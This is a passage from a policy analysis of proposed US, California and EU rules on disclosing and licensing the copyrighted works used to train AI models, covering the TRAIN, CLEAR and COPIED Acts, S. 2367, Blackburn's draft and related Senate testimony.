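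A more accurate test might still be poor evidence in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that an outsider cannot measure how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer used a work, because that would require an otherwise identical model trained without it.

Owners can sometimes find evidence of training without asking the developer. If a model reproduces long passages of a book, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *Harry Potter*, it must have been trained on a copy of those passages, though not necessarily on the book itself. An owner can also hide a random string of text in a work before publishing it and later check whether a model assigns that string an unusually high probability. Neither method is much help to a songwriter whose songs came out years ago and were never famous, so she probably has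 to ask the developer.

### Trade secrets

Chen objects that training collections and the methods of processing them are often proprietary. In *New House Bill On AI Transparency Aims To Pull Back The Curtain*, Walter (2026), a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, expected critics of the bill to raise the same concern. The bill partly addresses it by limiting whose works an owner can ask about and what she can do with the answer. A judge can also narrow a subpoena that would reveal trade secrets. Walter notes that a California law in effect since January 2026 already requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data that covers its sources and whether it includes copyrighted works.

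A list of 23 country songs reveals almost nothing, but the trade secret objection is stronger for large catalogs. Suppose a publisher asks about 200,000 books and learns that the developer used 60,000. If nearly all of the 60,000 are also in a known shadow library and few of the other 140,000 are, the publisher has good evidence of where the books came from, even though the bill does not require the developer to reveal its sources. Few judges are likely to protect that information as a trade secret. But comparing the books the developer used with those it didn't could also reveal a lawful method of choosing training books, which a competitor would like to know.

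The bill's wording adds to the problem because it requires a developer to disclose "the copies or records requested by the subpoena," which suggests that the copyright owner chooses between them. Copies of the processed files could show how the developer cleans its text. Congress could avoid most of the problem by letting the developer answer with a list unless a judge orders more.

### Mass filings and the cost to small developers

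EFF's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Respondent–Appellee CoxCom* (2024) warned that subpoenas issued by clerks would encourage copyright trolls, owners who make their money mainly from lawsuits and settlements. A troll demands slightly less than a legal defense would cost the target, and the brief cites an estimate that hundreds of thousands of US households have received such a demand. The brief concerns section 512(h), but Chen similarly questions whether the TRAIN Act's penalties for bad faith would prevent strategic misuse.

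EFF's own figures complicate its argument. It reports that, by one measure, trolls' suits against unnamed defendants made up 58 percent of federal copyright cases in 2015. Those were ordinary lawsuits in which a judge had to approve the subpoena, so judicial approval does not stop mass filing. A large developer is also much harder to frighten into settling than a household.

The number of requests could still be a burden. Suppose 10,000 songwriters each ask about 40 songs, and each search takes five seconds. The searches would occupy one machine for about 23 days, which is trivial for a large company. But if an employee spends an hour checking each songwriter's papers and results, the checking would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working full time for a year. Organizations such as BMI could reduce the work by combining their members' requests. Congress could also limit how often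 one owner may ask about the same model.

Chamber of Progress argues that the bill could hinder competition in generative AI, and Chen expects it to increase compliance costs significantly. Chen's estimate assumes that developers would have to document every step from data collection to training, which the bill does not require. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model on a few thousand documents could search them in minutes. It would spend more on a lawyer to read the subpoena and decide how to respond, and being small would not reduce that cost. Federal rules require judges to protect people outside a lawsuit from significant expense when ordering them to produce documents, so a court might make the copyright owner pay part of the startup's costs. That would help the startup, but some of the small creators the subpoena is meant for could then not afford to use it. Exempting developers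 below a certain size would be simpler, but copyright owners could then not get records from small companies that had used pirated works.

### A low threshold

Levy complains that a section 512(h) request needs only a "pro forma affidavit." The TRAIN Act requires even less, because it doesn't make the owner identify the infringing material, as section 512(h) does. Chen believes owners would still have to do some informal investigation to form a good-faith belief, but the bill requires only that the belief be sincere.

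A stricter test would exclude most of the people the bill is meant to help, because they cannot get evidence from outside the developer. In the Twitter case, Chhabria required Bayside to show that the user's copying was probably not fair use. A similar rule for the TRAIN Act would force the songwriter to argue about fair use before she knew whether the developer had trained on her songs. Courts have less reason to impose that rule here, because Chhabria was protecting an anonymous speaker's First Amendment rights and training records do not identify a speaker.

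Congress could instead ask for facts the owner already knows. She could swear that her song was publicly available before the developer finished training the model, and say where. This would screen out requests that could not succeed, with almost no burden on anyone else.

### Orders from a clerk without a lawsuit

The constitutional objection comes from the Charter case. Article III of the Constitution allows federal courts to decide only actual cases and controversies, and Charter argued that a subpoena, as a court order, therefore requires an underlying case. Bye called the argument at least "colorable" and wrote that Congress may also have intruded on judicial power by compelling clerks to issue subpoenas. He did not decide either point, and the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on Verizon's similar argument.

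Judge Murphy, dissenting in the Charter case, thought the subpoena was constitutional. She reasoned that a clerk who checks a form and signs it exercises no judgment and so does not use judicial power. A recipient who wants a judge involved must object. She also listed other laws under which clerks issue subpoenas without a pending lawsuit, for election disputes, patent contests and railroad arbitrations.

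Her first argument applies equally well to the TRAIN Act. The examples are less helpful, because each involves a dispute already under way before another body. The federal government also defended section 512(h) by arguing that nobody would request a subpoena without a real controversy between an owner and an infringer. That argument is harder to make for a songwriter who is still trying to find out whether she has grounds for complaint. A developer that received one of the first TRAIN Act subpoenas would probably raise the issue, and the appeal could take years. Congress could reduce the risk by having a judge approve each request, but this would lose some of the speed that makes the subpoena attractive.

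### Ordinary discovery as an alternative

EFF prefers that copyright owners sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the internet provider. The judge can then attach conditions, such as giving the subscriber time to object or reviewing the name privately before the owner sees it. Bye also pointed to such suits as an alternative, but Murphy replied that they are slow and expensive.

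They are even less suited to training data. The film company in the Cox case knew that someone had shared its movie and needed to find out who. The songwriter knows which company built the music generator but not whether it copied her songs. To get discovery, she would first have to register at least one song, file a complaint that plausibly accuses the company of copying it, and survive a motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* could do this because there was already public evidence that the companies had used pirated book collections, while most songwriters have only a generated chorus that sounds familiar.

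Texas has a procedure that falls between a subpoena signed by a clerk and a full lawsuit. Its courts let people take testimony to investigate a possible claim before suing, if a judge finds that the likely benefit outweighs the burden. A federal version for training records would meet EFF's demand for a judge, and the songwriter wouldn't have to sue on a guess. But she would have to pay for a hearing, and she has almost no evidence to help the judge weigh the benefit.

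## The CLEAR Act and reporting to the Copyright Office

Under the CLEAR Act, the songwriter would not need a subpoena or a hearing to find out whether her songs were used in training. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to send the Copyright Office a notice describing the copyrighted works in its training data. The Office would post the notice online for anyone to read.

The TRAIN Act's subpoena process would begin only when an owner suspects a developer of copying their works, and the developer would then search only for that owner's works. The CLEAR Act would require developers to report all the registered works they copied, without waiting for a request. This would help owners who never thought to ask, but it would require much more work from developers, and it would succeed only if they can identify the works they copied.

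Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the CLEAR Act as S. 3813 on February 10, 2026. Schiff had proposed a similar reporting duty in the House in 2024 for anyone who creates or alters a training dataset, according to ETO AGORA. The new bill covers whoever uses the dataset, so a developer could not avoid reporting by buying one. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The American Institute of Physics' tracker entry, *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026*, lists no action since the bill's introduction.

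### What the developer would file

The bill introduced in the Senate applies to anyone who uses a training dataset to train or release a generative AI model. It has no exemption for universities, small companies or people who make no money from their models. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a free model on one singer's albums and posts the result would have to file a notice. A streaming service that adds a finished music generator to its app probably would not, because it doesn't use the training dataset itself.

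The notice must contain "a sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work in the training dataset," plus the dataset's web address if it is public. This requirement covers a work only if it is registered with the Copyright Office or, for sound recordings made before 1972, listed there by the owner. If the developer trained on 23 of the songwriter's songs and only 15 are registered, the notice can omit the other eight. The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026), expects this limit to encourage owners to register more works. Until they do, the limit favors publishers and record labels, which tend to register works routinely, over bloggers and most foreign authors.

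It is unclear what a "summary" of a song would be. A title, an author and a registration number would be enough for most owners, but the bill leaves the form and content of notices to the Register of Copyrights.

For a new model, the notice is due 30 days before the developer releases it or uses it commercially, even if only its own staff will use it. A bank that trained a model on newspaper archives for its analysts would have to file. The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators’ Work* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), mentions only notice before a "public release," which is narrower than the bill's text.

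The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Register would then have up to 180 days to issue regulations. Notices for older models would be due 30 days after that, which could be as late as 390 days after enactment. Developers of new models would get no such grace period and might have to file before the Register had decided what a notice should contain.

The rule for older models could also be impossible to obey if a developer has deleted its training files, because the CLEAR Act has no exception for lost data. Under the TRAIN Act, by contrast, a developer that deleted the files for a 2022 model could answer a subpoena by explaining that it had no records.

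### Penalties and who could sue

The Register could not investigate or sue a developer that failed to file. Only the owner of an unreported work could sue, in federal court. The court could impose a civil penalty, order the developer to stop using the work until it files, and make it pay the owner's legal costs. The CLEAR Act refers only to "the owner," whereas the TRAIN Act expressly includes creators who gave up their copyrights in return for royalties. A songwriter who made such a deal might therefore have to rely on her publisher to sue under the CLEAR Act.

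The penalty is at least $5,000 for "each instance" of failing to submit the required notice. For a developer that trained on 100,000 registered books and filed nothing, the minimum would be $5,000 if the missing notice counts as one instance, or $500 million if each unreported book does. However, the bill caps a developer's civil penalties at $2.5 million a year, which is 1/600 of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz*.

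The cap could make it cheaper for a developer not to file a notice. A notice listing those 100,000 books would give their owners evidence for infringement suits. If the owners had registered in time and the developer lost on fair use, the ordinary minimum of statutory damages would be $75 million. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which supports the bill, seems to have noticed the problem and wants to work with the sponsors to make sure the penalties are high enough to deter developers from ignoring the law.

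Copyright owners would have little incentive to sue, since the penalty goes to the Copyright Office and they would at best recover their costs. The law firm Snell & Wilmer compares the arrangement to a bounty, although a bounty is paid to the person who earns it. An owner might still sue to force the developer to file.

To win, she would also have to show that the developer used her song, which is what she was supposed to learn from the notice. The CLEAR Act contains no presumption in her favor and gives her no way to check a notice that leaves her out. A TRAIN Act subpoena would let her check, so the two bills, both sponsored by Schiff, would work better together than either would alone.

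### What a public database would change

The TRAIN Act would bar copyright owners from sharing, without permission, what they learn from a subpoena. CLEAR Act notices would be open to everyone, including people who own no copyrights. An actor whose films belong to a studio could look for them in the notices without asking the studio to request a subpoena. This may help explain why the 34 endorsers on Schiff's list include the Directors Guild and both branches of the Writers Guild, whose members often work on films and shows that studios own.

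Competitors could also read the notices, and a complete one would show them every registered work a developer had selected. Under the TRAIN Act, a developer answering a subpoena reveals its use of one owner's catalog to that owner. The trade secret objection is therefore stronger against the CLEAR Act. Bria, an AI company that trains its image models on licensed pictures, endorsed the bill anyway. It has less to fear from disclosure than developers that copied without permission, and might gain customers from it.

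### Disclosure rules in California and Europe

California and the European Union already require developers to disclose something about their training data, but neither requires a list of works.

California's A.B. 2013 has required developers to post high-level summaries of their training data on their websites since January 2026. It applies to generative systems released since the start of 2022. A summary covers the data's sources, copyright status and approximate size, and whether the developer bought or licensed it, among other things. OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements describe broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed data and material from users. The songwriter already suspected that the data included copyrighted works, and she would learn from these statements only that it probably did.

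The law has no penalty of its own, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it compels speech and takes trade secrets. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. A duty to publish a list of works would surely be challenged in court too, since this law requires only a general summary.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The CLEAR Act uses the same phrase, but would require a summary of each work rather than of the content as a whole. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe licensed, user and synthetic data in general terms. Most must also list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list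 fewer.

If that list includes a large lyrics site that carries the songwriter's songs, she has a reasonable lead, though not proof that the developer kept her pages after filtering. She will probably learn nothing from the list if her lyrics appear only on a fan's small website.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Early summaries came from Hugging Face, for its SmolLM3 model, and from the Swiss institutions behind Apertus. Both had already made much of their training data public, so their summaries are weak evidence of how much a more secretive developer would disclose.

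California's A.B. 412 would have gone further than A.B. 2013. Its last version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), would only have required developers to answer requests from copyright owners, which makes it closer to the TRAIN Act than to the CLEAR Act, although the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) introduces the bill as requiring developers to document the copyrighted works used in training. An owner would have sent registration numbers through a form on the developer's website, and the developer would have had 30 days to search its data and list any matches. An owner who got no answer would have had to give the developer another 30 days to fix the problem, and could then have sued for $1,000 for each day of delay or actual losses, whichever was greater.

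The bill also addressed several gaps in the TRAIN Act. It limited owners to one request per model each quarter unless they had important new information. It required a search that could catch excerpts and slightly altered copies, and it exempted models trained entirely on free public datasets or on works licensed for training.

According to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, the Assembly passed the bill 45–16 in May 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 12–0 in June 2026. It stalled when the Appropriations Committee held it on August 13. The legislative session has since ended, so its supporters would have to start again.

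| Rule | When the developer discloses | What it discloses | Who can see it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR Act | Before release or commercial use | Each registered work | Everyone | In committee; lapses January 3, 2027 |
| A.B. 2013 | Before making the system available | General description of the data | Everyone | In force |
| A.B. 412 | Within 30 days of a request | The requester's registered works | The requester | Failed |
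| EU AI Act | When the model enters the EU market | Types of data, large public datasets and main web domains | Everyone | In force; older models have until August 2027 |

### Whether a developer could list the works

EFF's complaint about A.B. 412 is that developers have no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to check against. This complaint applies more strongly to the CLEAR Act, because no owner tells the developer which works to look for.

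The Copyright Office's online catalog records titles, authors and registration numbers, but not the works themselves, so a developer cannot simply compare its data with the catalog. How much this matters depends on the kind of work. Suppose a developer has collected a novel, a photograph and a fan's copy of the songwriter's chorus.

The novel is fairly easy to find in the catalog because its title page gives the title and author, and software can search for both. Common titles and pen names will cause some mistakes.

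A photograph may have no title or name attached. The photographer may have registered it in a group of several hundred pictures under a single title, in an entry that doesn't describe what it looks like. Even a careful developer could fail to identify it.

The chorus falls somewhere in between. The fan's page probably names the song and the singer, but the catalog entry may be under the songwriter's name or her publisher's. Music has a better list than most fields. A 2018 law led to a public database that matches songs with their writers, publishers and recordings, but it does not contain the lyrics.

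Neither senator addressed this problem when announcing the bill. Curtis said it provided "clear expectations for companies," but that is hard to accept while nobody knows what a notice must contain. Supporters can fairly reply that the limit to registered works makes the task smaller, and that developers choose what to copy and could keep better records of it. Snell & Wilmer advise developers to start logging their training material now. Good records would largely solve the problem for books that a developer buys or downloads as books. They would help much less with billions of web pages, because a log of addresses does not show which photographs on those pages are registered.

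A.B. 412 took a more practical approach by letting the owner supply the registration number. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, still called such requests "often impossible to satisfy." The objection had some merit, because a registration number leads only to a catalog entry and the bill did not require the owner to provide a copy suitable for training. This spared artists from giving a clean file to the company they suspected, but a low-resolution image or a digital fingerprint would also have protected them.

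The Alliance also complained that the demands did not correspond to any accepted theory of infringement. The same is true of the CLEAR Act, which would penalize a missing notice even if the training was fair use. But this is a weak objection to a disclosure law, since food companies also have to list lawful ingredients. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote A.B. 412, made a similar point at a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, saying the bill did not address "whether or how models can be trained."

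EFF also argues that owners do not need a new law. In a letter opposing A.B. 412, Alajaji (2026) cited the many pending lawsuits as evidence that copyright holders are not powerless. The suits show that some owners can enforce their rights, but owners who cannot tell whether a developer used their works are the least likely to have sued.

Congress could meet the main objection by limiting the reporting duty to works whose owners have given the Copyright Office a digital fingerprint. The Office would combine the fingerprints into one file, and each developer would compare its training data with that file before releasing a model. This would create the list that EFF says is missing, but the Office would have to build and maintain it, and the duty would not benefit owners who never submitted a fingerprint. Without such a list, developers could realistically report most commercially published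 books but not most photographs.

### Who controls the Copyright Office

The Register could make the CLEAR Act nearly meaningless or extremely demanding. One Register might accept a link to a dataset and a line about each identifiable book, while another might require a registration number for every photograph. It therefore matters who appoints and can fire the Register.

The Librarian of Congress currently appoints the Register. SCOTUSblog reports that Carla Hayden, then the Librarian, chose Shira Perlmutter in October 2020, and that President Trump fired Hayden on May 8, 2025. The administration then tried to fire Perlmutter, shortly after her office released its draft report on AI training. The timing led many people to suspect a connection but does not prove one. Perlmutter sued, arguing that Todd Blanche, whom Trump had named acting Librarian, did not validly hold the post and could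 not remove her.

A trial judge refused to protect her job during the case, but a divided appeals court protected it in September 2025. In a statement accompanying the D.C. Circuit's order (2025), Judge Pan wrote that the Register is part of the legislative branch and that only the Librarian may remove her. The administration argued that the Register "plainly exercises executive powers," such as issuing regulations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denied Rehearing in Copyright Chief Reinstatement Case* (2025).

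The Supreme Court left the order in place on June 30, 2026, but noted that this was "not a ruling on the merits" (Macagnone, 2026, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*). Perlmutter filed her main appeal brief on August 31 and was still running the Office (Robertson, 2026, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*). Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* covers the administration's latest request to remove her, from early October.

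The CLEAR Act would complicate this dispute by giving the Register new power to write rules for private companies. That would strengthen the argument that she does executive work and must answer to the president. If the courts decide instead that she belongs to the legislative branch, a developer could argue that Congress cannot have its own officer regulate the industry. That argument might fail, because the D.C. Circuit held in 2012 that the Library acts as part of the executive branch when it regulates copyright, but it could still delay the first notices.

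H.R. 6028, the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, would settle much of this by having the president appoint the Register, subject to Senate confirmation. Leaders of four congressional committees would first recommend three people, whom the president "may consider" but need not choose. The Register would serve a ten-year term and would no longer need the Librarian's approval for regulations. Bloomberg Law's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026) describes the bill as a step toward letting the president fire the Register as well as appoint one, so the fixed term may offer little protection.

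Heller (2026) reports in *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* that supporters argue much of the Office's work is executive anyway. Heller also reports that former Representative Bob Goodlatte, who proposed a similar change in 2017, has lobbied on the bill for Disney. A large copyright owner might later regret such a change, since the current administration backs OpenAI on training and could appoint a Register who shared its view.

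EFF opposes the bill even though it thinks the Office already favors the entertainment industry. In *Congress Just Rushed Through A Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, Mullin (2026) objects that Congress held no hearings on the bill. He predicts that presidents will choose Registers who share their policy views and that copyright industries will lobby harder over the choice. His prediction is plausible, and the CLEAR Act would give AI developers reason to lobby just as hard.

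The House passed H.R. 6028 by voice vote on June 8, 2026, and the Senate received it the next day. LegiScan's *US HB6028* records no action after that, and the bill will lapse on January 3 unless the Senate passes it first. Whether or not it passes, who serves as Register would matter less if the CLEAR Act's sponsors specified in their bill what a notice must contain for each kind of work.

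## Bills that would let creators sue over unlicensed training

Two Senate bills and a discussion draft would make developers liable for training without permission, whereas the TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act would only require disclosure. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would give individuals a new right to sue over their data. The COPIED Media Act would ban training on works that carry a label of origin. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would take away the fair use defense.

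The three bills would treat the same news article very differently. Suppose a regional newspaper publishes a staff reporter's article on its website. The newspaper owns the copyright, as employers usually do. A developer copies the article without permission and uses it to train a commercial chatbot. Under current law, the newspaper could register the article and sue, and the developer would argue fair use.

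### A right to sue for individuals

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2367 in July 2025. The bill, the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would make anyone who uses an individual's "covered data" without consent liable to that individual. Covered data includes anything "generated by an individual" that copyright protects, registered or not. It also includes information that someone could reasonably link to a specific person, such as a name or a browsing history.

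If a reporter writes an article about a mayor and her newspaper owns it, the newspaper probably could not sue under the bill. The bill allows suits against any "person," which normally includes companies, but only an "individual" can sue, and courts ordinarily read that word to mean a human being. The reporter probably could sue because she wrote the article, and the mayor might have a claim because it contains information about him.

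This would complicate licensing, because a developer that paid the newspaper for the article would apparently still need the reporter's consent. Her consent must be a "clear, affirmative act", given in advance and for that specific use. If the newspaper wants to pass her work to a developer, whoever asks for her consent must name that developer to her, separately from any general terms and conditions. The newspaper therefore could not, when hiring her, get her consent to deals it had not yet made.

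Consent is also invalid if a company obtained it by coercion or deception, or demanded it as a condition of using a service that does not need the data. For example, a social network could not require users to let it train AI on their data to have an account. Publishers want similar protection. According to a submission in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, Google removes publishers from search results if they refuse to let it use their content for an AI product. But a newspaper company could not use the consent rule against Google, because the bill protects only individuals.

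A successful plaintiff would recover actual losses, three times the developer's profits from using the plaintiff's data, or $1,000, whichever is greatest. The court could also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order the developer to stop. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Senate Bill Would Ban Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) lists treble damages among the penalties, but the bill triples only profits. For most people, the $1,000 would be the largest sum. If a developer made a $1 billion profit from a model trained on the work of 10 million people, an equal share would be $100 each, or $300 after tripling. At the $1,000 minimum, the developer would owe all 10 million people a total of $10 billion. They could realistically claim it together, because the bill voids agreements that would force them into arbitration or keep them out of a class action.

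The minimum seems to apply to each person, not each work. The novelist David Baldacci has told senators that AI companies took at least 44 of his books. S. 2367 would guarantee him $1,000, compared with $33,000 in statutory damages under the Copyright Act if he had registered the books in time and won. The bill would be more useful to people who never registered their works.

The bill makes consent the only defense and does not mention fair use. The Copyright Act provides that fair use "is not an infringement of copyright," but the reporter would not be suing for infringement. A developer might therefore win on fair use against the newspaper and still owe the reporter money for the same training. The developer could argue that Congress did not mean to punish copying that copyright law allows, but little in the bill's wording supports that argument.

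The bill also covers uses outside AI, because it lists training as only one example of using covered data. Read literally, it would require a critic to get a novelist's consent to quote her in a paid review, and the newspaper to get the mayor's consent to report on his bridge. A court would almost certainly refuse to apply the bill that way, but the sponsors could avoid the problem by limiting it to AI systems.

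### A ban that depends on labels

The COPIED Media Act is mainly a response to deepfakes. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, puts the threat deepfakes pose to democracy first and the protection of journalists and artists second. This focus helps explain why the bill's training ban depends on labels. The U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) calls these labels "content provenance information," machine-readable records of where digital content came from and what has happened to it since. The label on a news photo might identify the photographer, the newspaper and any edits.

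The bill would first have the Commerce Department work with industry on voluntary standards for the system. Two years after enactment, companies that sell tools for creating content would have to give users the option of attaching a label. Large platforms (those with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users) could not remove labels, except for security research. Nobody else could knowingly remove one to further an unfair or deceptive practice.

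Under the training ban, nobody could knowingly use a labeled work for a commercial purpose to train an AI system without the owner's "express, informed consent." The developer would also have to follow the owner's terms, including any payment. The ban has no two-year delay, so it would immediately protect works that already carry labels.

If the newspaper had labeled the bridge article, it could sue without registering the copyright. It could ask for a court order to stop the violation, compensation for its losses, and its legal costs, but the bill provides no minimum award or punitive damages. The unpaid license fee should count as a loss. Judge Chhabria rejected that argument as circular in *Kadrey*, but here the bill itself would require permission. The newspaper would have to sue within four years of when it discovered, or should have discovered, the violation. The Federal Trade Commission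 and state officials could also enforce the ban, which would help a newspaper that could not afford a lawsuit.

The developer could answer that it had consent, that its purpose was not commercial, or that it did not know about the label. The last defense could weaken the ban considerably, because the bill applies only to someone who "knowingly" uses labeled content, and software that extracts plain text from web pages may never check for labels. The bill is stricter about removed labels because it also covers a developer that "should know" of the removal, but only if the removal was itself illegal. If a reader pastes a labeled article into her small blog and the label is lost, a developer could probably train on her copy, because she is not deceiving anyone and her blog is not a large platform. Photographers would be better protected than reporters, since a label inside an image file normally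 stays in the file when it is copied.

In other ways the ban is very broad. It covers any system "that uses artificial intelligence or an algorithm," so it would have applied to ROSS's search engine if Westlaw had labeled its headnotes. It would also apply to a commercial spam filter.

*Senators propose COPIED Act* (2024), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, pointed out that the bill's 2024 version had no exceptions and did not mention fair use. The 2025 version doesn't mention fair use either. It preserves copyright owners' rights under other laws, but not the limits on those rights. An owner who attaches a label to a work could therefore get more protection against training than copyright law provides.

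The new text may also cover works that are out of copyright. It applies to any "work of authorship" and does not require that the copyright still be in force, so a company might label its scan of a Jane Austen novel and demand payment for training on it. A later reference to the "owner of copyright" suggests the drafters did not intend this.

### Removing the fair use defense

Blackburn's draft runs to nearly 300 pages, much of it on subjects other than copyright, such as child safety and platforms' liability for what users post, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Its copyright provisions would amend the fair use section of the Copyright Act to say that unauthorized copying to train AI "shall not constitute fair use," as quoted in the law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

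The newspaper would therefore bring an ordinary infringement suit. It would have to register the article first, and could claim statutory damages only if it had registered in time. The developer could argue that it had a license or that the newspaper had waited longer than three years to sue. Arguing that the article consists of facts would not help the developer much, because it copied the reporter's wording and not just the fact that the mayor wants to close the bridge, which anyone may report.

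The draft may also affect how AI is used after training. Fox Rothschild, another law firm, reads it as excluding fair use for "inference," or running a finished model to answer a request. But *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's summary of the March 2026 text, lists only training, fine-tuning, developing and creating AI. If Fox Rothschild is right, fair use would not cover a chatbot looking up the bridge article and summarizing it for a user either. That might matter more to the newspaper than the training, because a reader who gets the summary may never visit its website.

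*The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects most strongly to a provision in the draft under which AI output would infringe if it "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted works. Copyright owners now have to show that an infringing work is substantially similar to theirs. The foundation argues that all of a language model's output derives from its training data in some sense, so the provision would make virtually every major model illegal.

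That is the worst case, and a judge might read the new phrase more narrowly. The Copyright Act already gives owners control over derivative works, and courts generally require substantial similarity there too. But the draft does not define the phrase, so developers could not safely assume the narrower reading.

Blackburn's approach has changed since December 2025, when her office published an outline that included a right for individuals to sue, closely resembling the one in S. 2367. The outline would also have required developers to publish records of the data their systems used, with monthly updates for models that continually access new content. The March summary mentions neither. The change is an improvement for publishers because a copyright claim belongs to whoever owns the copyright. The Authors Guild welcomed the draft, according to *What They Are Saying*, published by Blackburn's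 office.

| | S. 2367 | COPIED Media Act | Blackburn draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue over the bridge article | The reporter and perhaps the mayor | The newspaper, if it attached a label; federal and state officials | The newspaper, after registering the article |
| Money available to a private plaintiff | Losses, triple profits or $1,000, plus punitive damages | Losses | Losses and the developer's profits, or statutory damages |
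| Main defenses | Consent | Consent, no label, no knowledge of the label, noncommercial purpose | License, late suit, no registration |
| Fair use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded for training |

### The case for requiring permission

Hawley chaired a hearing on AI training on July 16, 2025, and introduced his bill five days later. IPWatchdog's *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies’ Mass Theft* (2025) quotes him as saying that if the law offers an author like Baldacci no remedy, Congress needs to change it. Four of the five witnesses whose testimony appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute* (2026) thought that developers should pay for the works they use.

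Maxwell Pritt, who represents authors suing Meta, told the senators that companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars in staff and data centers cannot credibly claim that they are unable to pay authors anything. By Pritt's account, Meta assigned two people to work on licensing part-time and considered spending tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The company then decided that licensing would take too long and turned to pirated copies. Pritt's *Written Answers to Questions for the Record* (2025) includes a question from Senator Amy Klobuchar quoting court filings that called licensing "unreasonably expensive" and "incredibly slow." Assigning two people part-time is hardly a serious test of whether licensing can work. But Pritt's argument applies mainly to the largest companies, and a startup might not be able to pay.

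Baldacci was more concerned with control over his work. He licenses his novels to foreign publishers and film producers, and said he would listen to an offer from anyone. He rejected the comparison between a model and a young writer who learns by reading. He said he read everything by John Irving in college but could not remember every line, and that none of his own novels reads remotely like one of Irving's. He added that his publisher uses money from his books to take risks on new writers, so those writers also lose when his sales fall.

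The research on memorization partly supports his argument, at least for very popular books. But his complaint was about a plot that resembled his own, and copyright does not protect an author's style. S. 2367 might protect it, because the bill covers AI output that "imitates" a person's work. He would then have a right against AI companies that he has never had against human imitators.

Bhamati Viswanathan, a law professor, compared training on pirated books to drag racing in a stolen car, with one illegal act compounding another. If developers can take books from pirate sites, she argued, nobody has a reason to pay for them, and authors lose the incentive that copyright is meant to provide. However, she proposed enforcing existing licensing practices, telling the senators, "We don't even need new legislation in some ways." The law professors Nguyen and Porter (2025) also rely on existing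 law, arguing that training is unlawful copying under precedents dating back to the 1990s. If they are right, the bills would mainly save authors the time and cost of proving it.

Michael Smith, who studies the economics of piracy, described a 2020 review in which he and his colleagues examined more than 40 peer-reviewed papers. They concluded that piracy reduces creators' income and that enforcing copyright can reverse the damage. This is good evidence about people who download a film instead of paying for it. Smith had to infer that training would have similar effects, because a model does not usually replace a particular book the way a pirated copy does.

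Much of the testimony concerned piracy, but S. 2367 and Blackburn's draft would also apply to a developer that bought a paperback and scanned it, which Judge Alsup found lawful in *Bartz*. The COPIED Media Act would not cover the paperback, which has no machine-readable label, but it would cover a labeled e-book even if the developer had paid for it. Someone persuaded by the testimony about piracy could support a narrower law against training on pirated copies.

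A story from Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, is a better argument for requiring permission even when nobody has stolen anything. He once co-owned a restaurant with live music. A caller told him that the musicians had played 16 copyrighted songs and that he had to pay for using them. He protested, but started paying after asking a friend who had received a similar call. The restaurant had not pirated the songs, but it had used them to make money. However, the Copyright Act clearly gives songwriters a right over public performances, while it is still in dispute whether copyright owners have a comparable right over training.

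### The case for waiting

Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, was the only witness to defend the developers' fair use argument. He agreed with Alsup and Chhabria that training is highly transformative, because a trained model can translate, answer research questions or write something new. He also pointed out that university researchers, not technology companies, discovered that larger and more varied collections produce better models, a history he traces in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*. This history makes it harder to present large-scale training as a corporate scheme to avoid paying authors, but it has little bearing on whether a company may do the same thing for profit. Lee accepted that the companies' purpose is commercial.

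He did not argue that training is always fair use, and said the training itself might be unlawful if a model routinely reproduces the works it learned from. He thought authors should sue over such output, and Congress should wait for the appeals courts and perhaps the Supreme Court to rule. The written testimony of Lee (2025) cites judges who have called the questions novel and difficult. He also urged caution because the United States is competing with China.

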